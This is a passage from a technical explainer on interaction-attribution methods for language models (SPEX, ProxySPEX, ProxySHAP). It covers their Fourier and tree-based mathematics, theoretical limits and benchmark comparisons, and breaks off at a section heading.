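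An example from Li and colleagues shows why subtraction matters. It has four features and four non-zero coefficients: 2 for {2}, 4 for {2, 3}, 1 for {1, 3} and 1 for {1, 2, 3, 4}. One matrix sorts sets by whether they contain features 3 and 4, which puts {2, 3} in the same bin as {1, 3}. The other sorts them by features 1 and 2, which puts {2, 3} with {2}, so the largest coefficient is never alone in a bin. But {2} is alone under the first matrix, where its value of 2 is easy to read. The bin it shares with {2, 3} under the second matrix holds 6, and subtracting 2 leaves 4, so {2, 3} can be decoded.

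Kang and colleagues call their loop message passing, after the way engineers decode a related family of codes. Each bin sends its estimate to the coefficient, and the coefficient sends the average back to all its bins. The text describes an average, but the pseudocode adds up the estimates without dividing. Following the pseudocode would subtract three times the value of a coefficient found under all three matrices, and the next round would make the error worse, so the text must be the correct version.

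### Crowded bins and large sets

The loop gets stuck if too many bins hold several large coefficients. For very sparse spectra and three matrices, Li and colleagues prove that the loop almost always succeeds if each matrix has at least 0.41 bins per non-zero coefficient. At that ratio, 256 bins per matrix could handle about 630 coefficients. The theorem assumes that the non-zero coefficients belong to randomly chosen sets, and that the decoder can always recognise a bin with a single coefficient and identify that coefficient's set.

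Language models don't meet these conditions. Every word in a review may have some effect of its own, so a 1,000-word review can have 1,000 single-word coefficients, or about four per bin, before counting any interactions. Collisions also come in clusters. If two words have identical columns in M, their single-word coefficients share a bin, and so do the coefficients of any two sets that differ only in which of the two words they contain.

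SPEX can detect a coefficient only if it is large enough compared with everything else in its bin. Suppose the variance SPEX hasn't yet explained is spread over many small coefficients, so that each of the 256 bins gets an equal share. If the 0.9 threshold is treated as an ordinary correlation, a coefficient must account for 81% of the squared readings in its bin, or about 4.3 times as much as everything else there. It must therefore account for about 4.3/256, or 1.7%, of the unexplained variance. On DROP, where SPEX explained roughly half the variance, this is nearly 1% of the total. SPEX misses smaller coefficients unless the rest of their bin contains less variance than average.

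The threshold falls as SPEX removes coefficients, and it doubles each time b drops by one. With b = 6, it is close to 7% of the unexplained variance. SPEX uses about C·2^b·(p + 1) queries, so a small query budget requires a small b, which puts more coefficients in each bin. This is probably why Butler and colleagues found SPEX competitive with LASSO only when it had many queries.

The decoder cannot identify interactions of more than t features, even in clean bins. In the coin puzzle from the previous section, the ten-sentence coefficient would give readings of the same size under every shift, but the decoder could not identify a set that large. Setting t to 10 would let it do so, but would roughly double the number of shifts, and therefore the queries.

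An AND of ten features has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, most of them for sets of five features or fewer. The decoder could identify sets that small, but each bin would hold four coefficients, none of them dominant.

The lemma about misread signs is the only guarantee that Kang and colleagues give for decoding. They leave a theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work, so the evidence for SPEX is so far experimental. There is no theorem for how many queries it needs to reach a given accuracy on a spectrum like a language model's.

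### Why parity functions and not AND terms

Most of the same group had already tried this approach with AND terms in *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024). That method also sorts coefficients into bins and peels them off, but its shifts only hide features. Hiding any member of an AND term switches the term off, so a bin with one term equals either that term's full value or zero. This turns the search into group testing, a method from the Second World War. Army doctors could test pooled blood samples for syphilis and follow up only the positive pools.

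In simulations on exact data with 1,000 features and 100 non-zero terms, the method recovered the function perfectly from a tiny fraction of the masks. A second version handles noisy data, but its guarantee assumes independent Gaussian noise in every bin and non-zero terms of equal size. According to the 2024 paper, large models would probably need a more robust algorithm.

The weakness is the magnified noise mentioned earlier. Suppose each of the 256 answers in a batch has an independent error of size σ, which can represent all the small interactions that a sparse description leaves out. A Fourier bin averages all 256 answers with various signs, so its error is about σ/16. A Möbius bin adds and subtracts answers without dividing. A typical Möbius bin combines 16 answers and has an error of 4σ, and the largest combines all 256 and has an error of 16σ. A coefficient that stands out clearly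 in a Fourier bin can therefore disappear in the noise of a Möbius bin.

When one converts the fitted surrogate to AND terms, the weight for a set S is

(−2)^|S| · (sum of F(T) over all sets T that contain S)

In the toy function, the AND term for {1, 2} has weight 4 × 3 = 12, and those for {1} and {2} each have weight −2 × 3 = −6. The conversion can be applied to a short list of coefficients without adding up errors from hundreds of answers, and Kang and colleagues consider it unproblematic. But it still multiplies any error in the coefficient of a five-feature set by 32, and a missing coefficient similarly distorts the AND terms of its subsets. The converted weights for large sets are therefore less reliable than a high R² might suggest.

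Using the Fourier basis can also make a function less sparse. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that Fourier methods become slow when large AND terms dominate, because each term spreads over so many Fourier coefficients. They also show why random masks work poorly for AND terms. When masks keep half the features, two nested AND terms that differ by one feature have an overlap of about 0.71, whereas two different parity functions have an overlap of 0. Keeping fewer features reduces the overlap, but then a mask hardly ever keeps every feature in a term, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with d.

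An alternative to SPEX chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones. The algorithm starts with the sum of all the AND terms, which is the value of f with nothing hidden. It splits this sum into the terms that contain at least one of a chosen group of features and those that contain none, drops any part that equals zero, and keeps splitting until each part contains one term. For s terms of at most d features, the number of queries grows like s·d·log(n/d), which is provably close to the minimum. The algorithm has been tested on networks of logic gates and chemical reactions, where the answers are exact. How to handle noisy answers is still an open question, so it can't yet replace SPEX on language models.

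### Fixed masks, computing time and a direct alternative

SPEX fixes all its masks before the first query, so the queries can run in parallel. The most query-efficient algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues has to wait for each answer before choosing the next mask. Because its masks are fixed, however, SPEX keeps using queries on bins that turned out to be empty or that it has already decoded. Kang and colleagues suggest that future versions could use adaptive masks to reduce the number of queries.

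Apart from the model queries, the computation is light. Kang and colleagues count the steps for building the masks, running the small Fourier transforms and decoding the bins, and arrive at a total of order

2^b · (n·t·log n + n·b)

If the number of bins is proportional to the number s of large coefficients, and t is proportional to the maximum order d, this becomes s·d·n·log n. For 256 coefficients, order 5 and 1,000 features, that is about 13 million steps, up to a constant factor. A method that lists every interaction of that order would have to list about 8 trillion sets. Soft decoding multiplies the decoding time by a constant that depends on how many bit patterns it tries.

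The code isn't necessary for short inputs. With 30 features there are only 4,526 sets of up to three features, counting the empty one, and LASSO can fit a coefficient to each set's parity function directly. Kang and colleagues include this option in their software. They report that it usually gives more faithful surrogates than the Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap regressions, which fit AND terms, and they attribute the difference to the parity functions being orthogonal. In their view, a more refined SPEX would check n and d first and use the code only when there are too many sets to fit directly.

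## How ProxySPEX reads interactions off boosted trees

ProxySPEX replaces SPEX's designed masks and decoder with a proxy, a simpler machine-learning model fitted to the language model's outputs. The proxy is a collection of gradient-boosted decision trees, and a short rule gives the exact Fourier coefficients of each tree.

### The four steps

Butler and colleagues first draw masks uniformly at random and query the model on each one. Their main experiments used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n masks, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review.

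In the second step, ProxySPEX fits the trees. A decision tree sorts masks by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mask keeps the word "never". Each series of answers ends in a leaf, and the tree predicts the same value for every mask that reaches that leaf. Boosting builds many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. It multiplies each tree's prediction by a fraction, called the learning rate, before adding it to the total. At a rate of 0.1, boosting needs 44 trees for its predictions to reach 99% of their correct values, even for a function that a single tree could represent.

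Butler and colleagues try maximum depths of 3, 5 and unlimited, with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1. They choose among these 18 combinations by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the queries into five parts, fit the trees on four, score them on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. This requires 90 fits but no extra queries to the language model.

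The third step converts the fitted trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest, of which about 200 are usually enough.

The fourth step is optional. It takes the sets that survived and estimates their coefficients afresh, by regressing the model's answers on the parity functions of those sets. Butler and colleagues keep the new coefficients only if they lower the cross-validation error. The refit can help because boosting tends to leave coefficients too small. If 500 trees at a rate of 0.01 have to cover 50 separate interactions, each interaction gets about ten trees, which recover less than a tenth of its size. (Cross-validation would probably reject such a setting, but milder versions of the problem can remain.)

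### From a tree to its coefficients

The conversion rule comes from Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, who use it to compute Shapley values and trace it to work on learning theory from the early 1990s. Take a tree whose first split is on feature i. One branch handles the masks that hide i and the other handles the masks that keep it. With p_i equal to +1 when i is hidden and −1 when it is kept, the tree's prediction is

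t(m) = (1 + p_i)/2 · t_hidden(m) + (1 − p_i)/2 · t_kept(m)

For any mask, one of the two weights is 1 and the other is 0, so the formula simply selects the right branch. Multiplying it out gives half the sum of the two branches, plus p_i times half their difference. Multiplying a parity function by p_i adds feature i to its set. So if a set S has coefficient H(S) in the "hidden" branch and K(S) in the "kept" branch, the whole tree has

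coefficient of S = (H(S) + K(S)) / 2

coefficient of S with i added = (H(S) − K(S)) / 2

A leaf is a constant, so its only nonzero coefficient is the one for the empty set, which equals the leaf's value. The algorithm starts from the leaves and applies the rule at each split on the way up.

Suppose a tree returns 4 when the mask keeps both A and B, and 0 otherwise. It splits on A first. If the mask hides A, the tree stops at a leaf with value 0. Otherwise, it splits on B, with a leaf of 0 if the mask hides B and 4 if it keeps B.

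| Part of the tree | ∅ | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch where A is hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch where A is kept | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Whole tree | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, the leaves 0 and 4 give (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for the empty set and (0 − 4)/2 = −2 for {B}. In the third row, {B} gets (0 + (−2))/2 = −1 and {A, B} gets (0 − (−2))/2 = 1. If the mask keeps both features, the single-feature parities are −1 and the pair's is +1, so the four terms add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. If it keeps only A, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

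The spectrum of the whole collection is the sum of the individual trees' spectra, each scaled by the learning rate. This sum is exact, so any error in the result comes from the trees.

Each split can at most double the combined number of coefficients in its two branches, so a tree of depth d has at most 4^d coefficients, and T trees have at most T·4^d. This bound is loose because all branches share the empty set. Counting it once lowers the maximum to (4^d + 2)/3 per tree, which is 22 for depth 3 and 342 for depth 5. The trees also share the empty set, so 500 trees of depth 3 have at most about 10,500 coefficients, rather than 32,000.

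Without a depth limit, the number of coefficients can grow exponentially with the number of splits on a path, and a single path of 30 splits can produce a billion. Thies and colleagues later found a way to score interactions without this growth.

The rule also implies that a tree of depth d contains no interaction of more than d features, because every set in its spectrum lies along one path from the root to a leaf. Each leaf is a kind of AND term, active only when the mask keeps certain features and hides certain others, so its coefficients cover all the subsets of its features and have equal size. Unless the leaves happen to cancel, the output of ProxySPEX will therefore tend to look nested whatever the language model does, so nesting in that output is not evidence of hierarchy in the model.

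### The version in the shapiq library

Most users will use a slightly different version of ProxySPEX. On the PyPI page for their own package, *Spectral Explainer*, the developers encourage people to use the shapiq versions of SPEX and ProxySPEX, which are maintained more often.

By default, shapiq fits the trees with LightGBM, a boosting library. It searches eight combinations of settings: 500 or 1,000 trees, a depth of 3 or 5 (but not unlimited depth), and the same two learning rates. It then keeps the largest coefficients until they make up 95% of the trees' variance. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared change in the trees' predictions from this truncation is at most about 5% of that variance.

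shapiq always runs the refit unless the trees have no more coefficients than the input has features. The refit uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. The paper's ProxySPEX settings include a LASSO penalty, so Butler and colleagues presumably used LASSO for this step.

Finally, shapiq converts the coefficients to AND terms, then converts those to an interaction index. By default, it reports a version of the Shapley interaction index for sets of at most two features. Larger interactions still contribute to those scores, but shapiq doesn't list them separately unless the user raises the maximum order.

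A newer release of shapiq also accepts XGBoost (another boosting library) or a single decision tree as the proxy, and rejects linear proxies. If the chosen boosting library isn't installed, the code issues a warning and uses a single tree, which is a much weaker proxy, as explained below.

### Why greedy trees find staircases

The standard algorithm grows a tree greedily. At each node, it evaluates each feature separately and splits on the one that reduces the squared error most. With random masks, that is the feature most strongly correlated with the output among the masks that reach the node. The algorithm doesn't check whether two features would be useful together.

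This works well on what theorists call a staircase, such as

f = p_1 + p_1p_2 + p_1p_2p_3

Over all masks, only feature 1 correlates with f, so the tree splits on it first. Among the masks that hide feature 1, p_1 is 1 and f becomes 1 + p_2 + p_2p_3, so feature 2 now has a visible effect. After the tree splits on feature 2, feature 3 also has a visible effect. The tree reaches a three-way interaction in three steps, comparing only single features at each step.

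When f = p_1p_2, the algorithm fails at the first split. The average of f is zero whether feature 1 is kept or hidden, and the same is true for feature 2. Neither stands out from the hundreds of irrelevant features, so the algorithm splits on whichever feature happens to correlate with the output in the sample. Feature 2 would correlate with the output after a split on feature 1, but the algorithm has no basis for choosing feature 1 first.

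Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) turned this into a theorem in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*. The theorem requires the function to have the "merged staircase property", which means that the sets in its spectrum can be listed in an order where each set adds at most one feature that hasn't appeared before. This condition is weaker than full nesting. For example, p_1 + p_2 + p_1p_2p_3 satisfies it because the triple adds only feature 3, even though no pair has a nonzero coefficient.

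Suppose f depends on r of the n features. If f has the property, and its coefficients don't cancel in some special way, a greedy tree reaches a small error with on the order of 2^r·log n queries. If f lacks the property, the error stays large unless the number of queries grows exponentially with n. The greedy search causes this difference. The best possible tree would need few queries in both cases, but finding it takes far more computation.

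The theorem assumes binary features that are independent and evenly balanced. ProxySPEX's random masks meet this assumption, though Tan and colleagues note that hardly any real dataset does. The theorem also assumes that f depends on only a few features, which fits less well because many words in a review can each have a small effect.

For a 300-word review with 20,000 random masks, their bounds imply that if the output is a pure parity of two words, a greedy tree has at most an 11% chance of splitting on either word on the way to any given leaf. Its average R² is therefore at most 0.11, however deep the tree is.

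A small effect from one of the words is enough to remove the exponential dependence on the number of features. In simulations with 10 to 50 features, Tan and colleagues compared p_1p_2 with p_1p_2 + 0.02·p_1 and found that the dependence disappeared with the extra term, which accounts for only 0.04% of the variance. By this standard, the "never fails" example avoids the problem because each word alone accounts for nearly 4% of the variance, but a perfectly symmetrical double negative would still have it.

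Nesting alone doesn't guarantee that a tree will find an interaction with few queries, because the lower-order coefficients may be small. When answers are noisy, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the first coefficient the tree has to detect. Even if the model's answers are deterministic, the effects of all the other words act much like noise. An AND of r features is fully nested, but each of its coefficients has only 1/2^r of the term's weight. Tan and colleagues show that a greedy tree needs roughly 4^r queries to find it, ignoring smaller factors, which is about 1,000 for an AND of five words and about a million for an AND of ten.

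Butler and colleagues cite this work as proof that trees learn staircases, but the positive result covers only single trees. The negative result also covers random forests, and neither covers boosting. Boosting should do somewhat better on the hard cases because its many trees give it more chances to split on the right word by luck. In 500 trees of depth 3, there are 1,500 splits with another split below them. If these fell at random on 300 words, about ten would land on one of the two words in a pure pair, and the next split could then find the other word. For a pure parity of five words, a path would have to split on four of them in a row by luck, and even 5,000 trees of depth 5 would probably not contain such a path.

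### Adding trees up or averaging them

A language model's output usually depends on several interactions at once, and a single tree is an inefficient way to represent a sum of effects. Suppose ten words each have a separate effect on the score. To represent this exactly, a single tree has to split on all ten words along every path, which takes 1,024 leaves. With 20,000 queries, each leaf gets about 20. Boosting can represent the same function with ten trees of one split each, so each leaf averages over about 10,000 queries.

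Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, analysed this weakness. They show that a tree's expected error is at least

(variance of f within the leaves) + (number of leaves) · σ² / (2N)

where N is the number of data points and σ² is the variance of the noise. More leaves reduce the first term but increase the second. On a sum of many effects, a tree needs a great many leaves before the first term becomes small. A cleverer choice of splits wouldn't solve the problem, since it comes from predicting each leaf's value using only the data in that leaf. The effect of word 1 is the same whether or not the mask keeps word 2, but a tree that has split on word 2 has to learn it twice.

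A random forest fits each tree independently to the whole function, using resampled data, and averages the results. In boosting, each tree is fit to the error the earlier trees leave, so one tree can capture one interaction and the next tree another. Butler and colleagues say this is why boosted trees beat forests in their tests. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem they cite is about single trees, and a forest need not be as inefficient as its members because averaging reduces some of the noise. The theorem also assumes that separate samples are used to choose the splits and compute the leaf averages.

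### Two synthetic tests

To compare proxies, Butler and colleagues built two kinds of artificial function with known spectra. Both kinds start from ten randomly chosen sets of five features.

- The "peak" function has a coefficient on each of the ten sets and nowhere else. It is sparse but has no hierarchy at all.
- The "complete hierarchy" function has a coefficient on each of the ten sets and on every one of their subsets. If the sets don't overlap, that makes 310 non-empty sets.

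In both cases, they drew each coefficient at random between −1 and 1. They then fitted four kinds of proxy to random masks: LASSO on single features, random forests, neural networks with one to three hidden layers, and boosted trees. They tuned each proxy's settings by cross-validation.

Boosted trees were far more faithful than the other three on the complete hierarchy, but they did badly on the peak function. Both results fit the theory. A peak function lacks the merged staircase property, and a tree of depth 3 can't represent a five-way interaction.

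The hierarchy function's construction guaranteed that LASSO would do poorly on it. Only 50 of the 310 sets are single features, and all the coefficients have the same expected size, so single features account for about 16% of the variance, far less than on short film reviews. The comparison with forests and neural networks is more informative because both can represent interactions. Boosted trees also outperformed all three alternatives on real film reviews of 256 to 512 words, which is better evidence for using them on language.

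Thies and colleagues point out that any regression model could serve as the proxy, provided that one can extract its interactions efficiently, so fit isn't the only criterion. For trees, the recursive rule makes this extraction possible. A linear model with a term for each interaction is even easier to read, but it needs too many terms as n and the interaction order grow.

The peak function should be close to ideal for SPEX. Its ten coefficients rarely collide when spread over 256 bins, there are no small coefficients to cause misread signs, and five features is just within the decoder's limit. But Butler and colleagues tested only proxies on it. For functions like this, Tan and colleagues mention trees that test pairs of features at each split, which would find a pure two-way parity. Testing sets of k features makes the computation for each split grow like n^k, so finding five-way peaks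 this way would require the exhaustive search that SPEX and ProxySPEX were designed to avoid.

### What random masks make possible

ProxySPEX works with any sample of random masks, so it can reuse old queries. Butler and colleagues applied it to 300,000 training runs, each on a random half of an image dataset, that Ilyas and colleagues had already done for a different method. SPEX couldn't have used those runs because its masks have to form complete batches with matching shifts.

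Random masks are also easier to use in practice. A user can stop after any number of queries, check the cross-validation score, and add more queries if the fit is poor, whereas in SPEX raising b by one doubles the number of queries. A failed query loses ProxySPEX only one data point, but in SPEX it affects every bin in the batch, because each bin depends on all the answers in that batch.

ProxySPEX has no decoding step, so crowded bins and misread signs can't cause errors. Tree depth limits the order of the interactions, much as t does in SPEX, but cross-validation chooses the depth.

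The drawback is that ProxySPEX depends on hierarchy. Random masks also contain information about a five-way peak, since its parity function correlates with the model's answers on any large sample. But detecting that correlation requires checking that particular set, and greedy trees reach it only through smaller sets.

### When the trees are wrong

The two methods also tend to fail differently. When SPEX can't decode a bin, it leaves the bin out. Boosted trees always produce a spectrum, but Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees fit poorly, the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning. Thies and colleagues object more generally that even a perfect extraction gives the proxy's interactions, which are not necessarily the model's.

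Trees can produce false interactions even from a purely additive function. Take f = 2p_1 + p_2 + p_3. The first split is on feature 1. In each branch, features 2 and 3 are equally useful, so chance differences in the sample decide between them. Suppose the "hidden" branch splits on 2 and the "kept" branch on 3. The extraction rule then gives

t = 2p_1 + ½p_2 + ½p_3 + ½p_1p_2 − ½p_1p_3

The tree has halved the effects of features 2 and 3 and introduced two false pairwise interactions of the same size. Boosting reduces this distortion because it adds only a fraction of this tree and fits later trees to the remaining errors. The false interactions mostly cancel with enough data, but some can remain when there are few queries.

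The refit corrects only some of the trees' errors. It estimates each coefficient from the model's own outputs, so a false pair on the list should get a coefficient near zero. But it can't add a set that the trees missed, and because it uses the same masks as the trees, it may fit some of the same chance patterns.

A better check is R² on fresh masks. By Parseval's identity, a faithful surrogate must also have accurate coefficients:

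Σ_T (F̂(T) − F(T))² = (1 − R²) · Var(f)

where F̂(T) is the reported coefficient and F(T) the true one. If a reported interaction doesn't exist in the model, its squared coefficient is part of the error on the left, so it can't exceed the total on the right. With an R² of 0.9, any interaction that accounts for more than 10% of the variance must therefore be real. But when 200 coefficients share the variance, the average one accounts for about half a percent, so this guarantee covers only the few largest.

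## Correcting the tree's errors with ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues proposed ProxySHAP in May 2026 as an improvement on ProxySPEX. It also fits boosted trees to masked queries, but uses them differently. Thies and colleagues argue that ProxySPEX loses accuracy because a deep tree can have exponentially many Fourier coefficients, so it has to discard most of them. They also object that the coefficients it keeps describe the trees, which may not behave like the model.

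The two methods also aim at different things. ProxySPEX looks for a short list of coefficients that predicts the model's outputs. ProxySHAP estimates an interaction index, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index, for sets of features up to a chosen order. These indices are linear, meaning that the index of a sum of two functions is the sum of their indices. Since f equals the trees' prediction f̂ plus the residual f − f̂,

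index of S for f = (index of S for f̂) + (index of S for f − f̂)

ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly from the trees. It estimates the second from the trees' errors on the masks it has already queried.

### Scoring a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf adds its value c to the prediction only for the masks that reach it. A tree is therefore a sum of leaf terms, and one can score each leaf separately.

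Suppose a leaf has the value 12, and a mask reaches it by keeping A and B and hiding C. For the pair {A, B}, the alternating sum f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) is 12 in every context that hides C and 0 in every context that keeps it. Half of all contexts hide C, and the Banzhaf index weights them equally, so the leaf contributes 6. In general, its contribution to the Banzhaf index of S is

± c / 2^(number of features on the path that are not in S)

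with a minus sign if S contains an odd number of the features that the path hides. If S contains a feature that isn't on the path, the leaf contributes nothing.

For the Shapley index, the divisor is (a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a), where a and b count the kept and hidden features on the path that are not in S. The leaf in the example contributes:

| Set | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| {A} or {B} | 3 | 2 |
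| {C} | −3 | −4 |
| {A, B} | 6 | 6 |
| {A, C} or {B, C} | −6 | −6 |
| {A, B, C} | −12 | −12 |

The three single-feature Shapley values add up to zero because this leaf is inactive both when the mask keeps everything and when it hides everything.

Scoring one set takes a single pass over the leaves. A path of 30 splits can produce a billion Fourier coefficients but contains only 435 pairs, and this method scores those pairs without computing the rest. The saving comes from scoring only small sets, since listing the interactions of every order would still take exponential time. On nine tabular datasets, Thies and colleagues found the method between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than Fourier extraction, except for third-order interactions in trees of depth 3, where Fourier extraction was sometimes slightly faster.

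This speedup matters less for language models because extraction happens only once, after all the queries, and a tree of depth 5 has at most 342 coefficients. In the ProxySHAP paper's runtime tests, ProxySHAP's advantage over ProxySPEX shrank as the assumed time per model call rose from zero to a tenth of a second.

### Reusing the queries to estimate the residual

Trees can remain wrong no matter how many masks one queries, so ProxySHAP needs the second term to guarantee that it would recover the exact index if it had all 2^n masks. It estimates this term with Maximum Sample Reuse, which Wang and Jia introduced for Banzhaf values.

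Each of these indices is a weighted sum of the function's values over all 2^n masks, where the weights are positive for some masks and negative for others. One can estimate the sum from a random sample by multiplying the function's value at each sampled mask by the mask's weight, dividing by the probability of drawing that mask, and averaging the results. Every query contributes to the estimate for every set, so no set requires separate queries. For the Banzhaf index with coin-flip masks, this amounts to averaging f times the parity function of S and multiplying the result by (−2)^|S|.

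The variance of this estimate grows with the square of the function's values, so ProxySHAP applies it to the residual rather than to f. If the residuals are a tenth the size of the outputs, the variance falls by a factor of about a hundred. Witter and colleagues had already used this approach for single features in 2025.

ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and to correct them. Trees usually fit their training masks better than new ones, so the residuals on those masks understate the true errors. But when Thies and colleagues split the masks into separate sets for the two steps, the results got worse, presumably because each step had less data.

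### How fast the noise grows

ProxySHAP normally draws masks so that every number of kept features, from 0 to n, is equally likely. For independent draws of this kind, Thies and colleagues bound the variance of the estimated correction. If r is the largest residual and N the number of queries, the bound for a Shapley interaction of order k grows like

r² · log n / N for k = 1

r² · n^(k−1) / N for k ≥ 2

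They also show that the bound is tight, since a constant function reaches this rate.

With 100 features and k = 3, n^(k−1) is 10,000. After 10,000 queries, the bound on the variance is about r², so the standard error could be as large as the largest residual. Bringing it down to a tenth of that would take a million queries. These figures ignore constant factors, but the proof contains an exact sum that one can evaluate. For 100 features, in the worst case where the residual has size r on every mask, it gives:

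| Order | Variance × N / r² | Standard error after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.03 r |
| 2 | 223 | 0.15 r |
| 3 | 5,770 | 0.76 r |

So the simple bound is somewhat pessimistic for triples, but a standard error of 0.1 r would still take about 580,000 queries.

The noise comes from masks that the sampler rarely draws and whose residuals the estimator multiplies by large numbers. The mask that keeps only the three features in question has a weight of 1/98 in their Shapley interaction, but the sampler draws it only about once in 16 million tries. If it is drawn, the estimator multiplies its residual by about 167,000 before averaging.

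The correction also adds noise to the estimate for every set. With 100 features there are 161,700 triples, and the trees assign exactly zero to any triple whose features never appear on the same path. The correction replaces nearly all of those zeros with noisy estimates.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP, because the residuals depend on the same masks that ProxySHAP uses to correct them, so Thies and colleagues also tested the correction on 32 tabular datasets. It reduced the error for pairs on datasets of up to 90 features, given enough queries, but increased the error for triples on datasets of more than 30 features, even with many queries. They recommend using the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1).

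They give the same advice for Banzhaf interactions, where the correction for pairs stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 queries. Variance can't fully explain this, because their exact formula for Banzhaf pairs gives a factor of only about 91 at 100 features, compared with 223 for Shapley pairs. Perhaps the trees already estimate Banzhaf interactions well enough to leave little to correct.

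A 300-word review is far longer than the inputs on which the correction has proved useful. At that length, ProxySHAP would normally run without the correction, which shapiq leaves off by default, and would report the interactions of the trees. This is the same complaint made against ProxySPEX. On long inputs, ProxySPEX arguably does more to correct its trees, because its optional refit uses the model's own outputs.

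### The benchmark

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, three sampling methods and KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits a weighted regression with a coefficient for every interaction up to the chosen order. They explained 30 inputs from each of 54 datasets.

| Data | Datasets | Features | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, up to 25 features | 22 | 12–25 | TabPFN, a neural network |
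| Tables, more than 25 features | 24 | 30–1,776 | boosted trees |
| Images | 5 | 14–25 | neural networks |
| Molecules | 2 | 25 and 35 | graph neural networks |
| Film reviews | 1 | 14 | DistilBERT |

The error measure is the sum of squared errors in the interaction scores, divided by the sum of the squared true scores. Perfect estimates have an error of 0, and a method that reports zero for every interaction has an error of 1. Calculating the error requires the true scores. For inputs of up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues could query every mask. For larger inputs, they used exact algorithms that exist only for particular kinds of model, such as trees.

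They report that ProxySHAP had a lower error than the other methods across datasets and interaction orders, often by several orders of magnitude. However, KernelSHAP-IQ did better on pairs in some datasets with 33 to 36 features when it had a large budget. For triples and for larger inputs, it needed too many queries or too much computation to compete.

The benchmark's only language task, the film reviews, is very small. Fourteen features have 16,384 possible masks, fewer than SPEX uses on a long review, so explaining these reviews doesn't require a proxy. The benchmark contains no generative language model.

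The three largest datasets have 1,024, 1,617 and 1,776 features, and the last has nearly 1.6 million pairs. On these datasets, ProxySHAP estimated pairwise interactions more accurately and faster than ProxySPEX. But the models being explained were boosted trees, as in all 54 datasets with more than 35 features. Boosted trees should be easier to fit to other boosted trees than to a language model. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but say that ProxySHAP keeps its advantage on the models that aren't trees.

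Two more tests support that reply on medium-sized inputs. One used artificial sums of AND terms with 70 and 90 features. The other used CLIP, the image-and-caption model that Butler and colleagues also studied, on 200 captioned images with about 60 to 72 features each. No true scores exist for CLIP, so Thies and colleagues added and removed features in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the output changed. With budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, uncorrected ProxySHAP gave a better trade-off between quality and computing time than ProxySPEX. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and didn't improve the result.

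### What the comparison measures

Thies and colleagues ran every proxy method with XGBoost's default settings of 100 trees, a depth of 6 and a learning rate of 0.3. This makes sense for comparing what the methods do with the same trees, but it isn't how people normally run ProxySPEX. Butler and colleagues tune the trees and use at least 500 of them, as does shapiq.

Better trees might not have closed the gap, however. On inputs with more than 1,000 features, Thies and colleagues also tried 2,000 trees of depth 3, which is close to the settings their own tuning tended to select. ProxySHAP's error fell at every budget, while ProxySPEX's didn't improve. In another test, going from 10 trees to 200 clearly helped ProxySHAP when it had many queries, but hardly helped ProxySPEX.

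Truncation seems to be the bottleneck. The benchmark used the default cutoff of 95% of the trees' variance. When Thies and colleagues raised it, ProxySPEX's estimates moved closer to ProxySHAP's but took more computation. On one dataset with 85 features, even a cutoff of 99.9% discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and brought little improvement.

A 95% cutoff can remove every pairwise interaction. Suppose ten single features each account for 9.6% of the variance, and many small pairs share the remaining 4%. The single features together account for 96%, which passes the cutoff, so ProxySPEX drops every pair. If the single-feature coefficients are accurate, the surrogate still has an R² of 0.96, but its relative error on Banzhaf pairs is 1, the same as for a method that reports no interactions.

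Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX mainly to produce a short list of interactions that predicts the model's outputs, and dropping those pairs is the right choice for that purpose. The benchmark instead tests how well a method measures the strength of the interaction between two particular features, and for that use dropping them is a serious error. The cutoff is also adjustable, so the result is better evidence against the 95% default than against boosted trees with a Fourier readout.

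Good scores on one measure don't guarantee good scores on the other. Kang and colleagues found, for example, that SHAP predicts masked outputs less well as inputs get longer. Thies and colleagues did compute an R² for CLIP, and found that ProxySHAP needed far fewer queries than ProxySPEX to reach a given score. But their formula divides by the sum of the squared outputs without first subtracting the mean, so a surrogate that always predicts the average can score well above zero. Their R² values therefore aren't comparable with those that Butler and colleagues report.

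ProxySPEX has had one test on Shapley values, though only for single features. They follow from the spectrum by the formula

Shapley value of i = −2 · Σ F(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members. On their conference poster, Butler and colleagues compare ProxySPEX with KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method for estimating Shapley values. They counted how many of the ten features with the highest Shapley values each method found, using between 0.25 and 1 times n·log₂ n queries, or roughly 620 to 2,470 for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX did better on both film reviews and captioned images. Finding the top ten requires only a roughly correct ranking, so this is a much easier test than the relative error that Thies and colleagues use.

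## How much more faithful the explanations are

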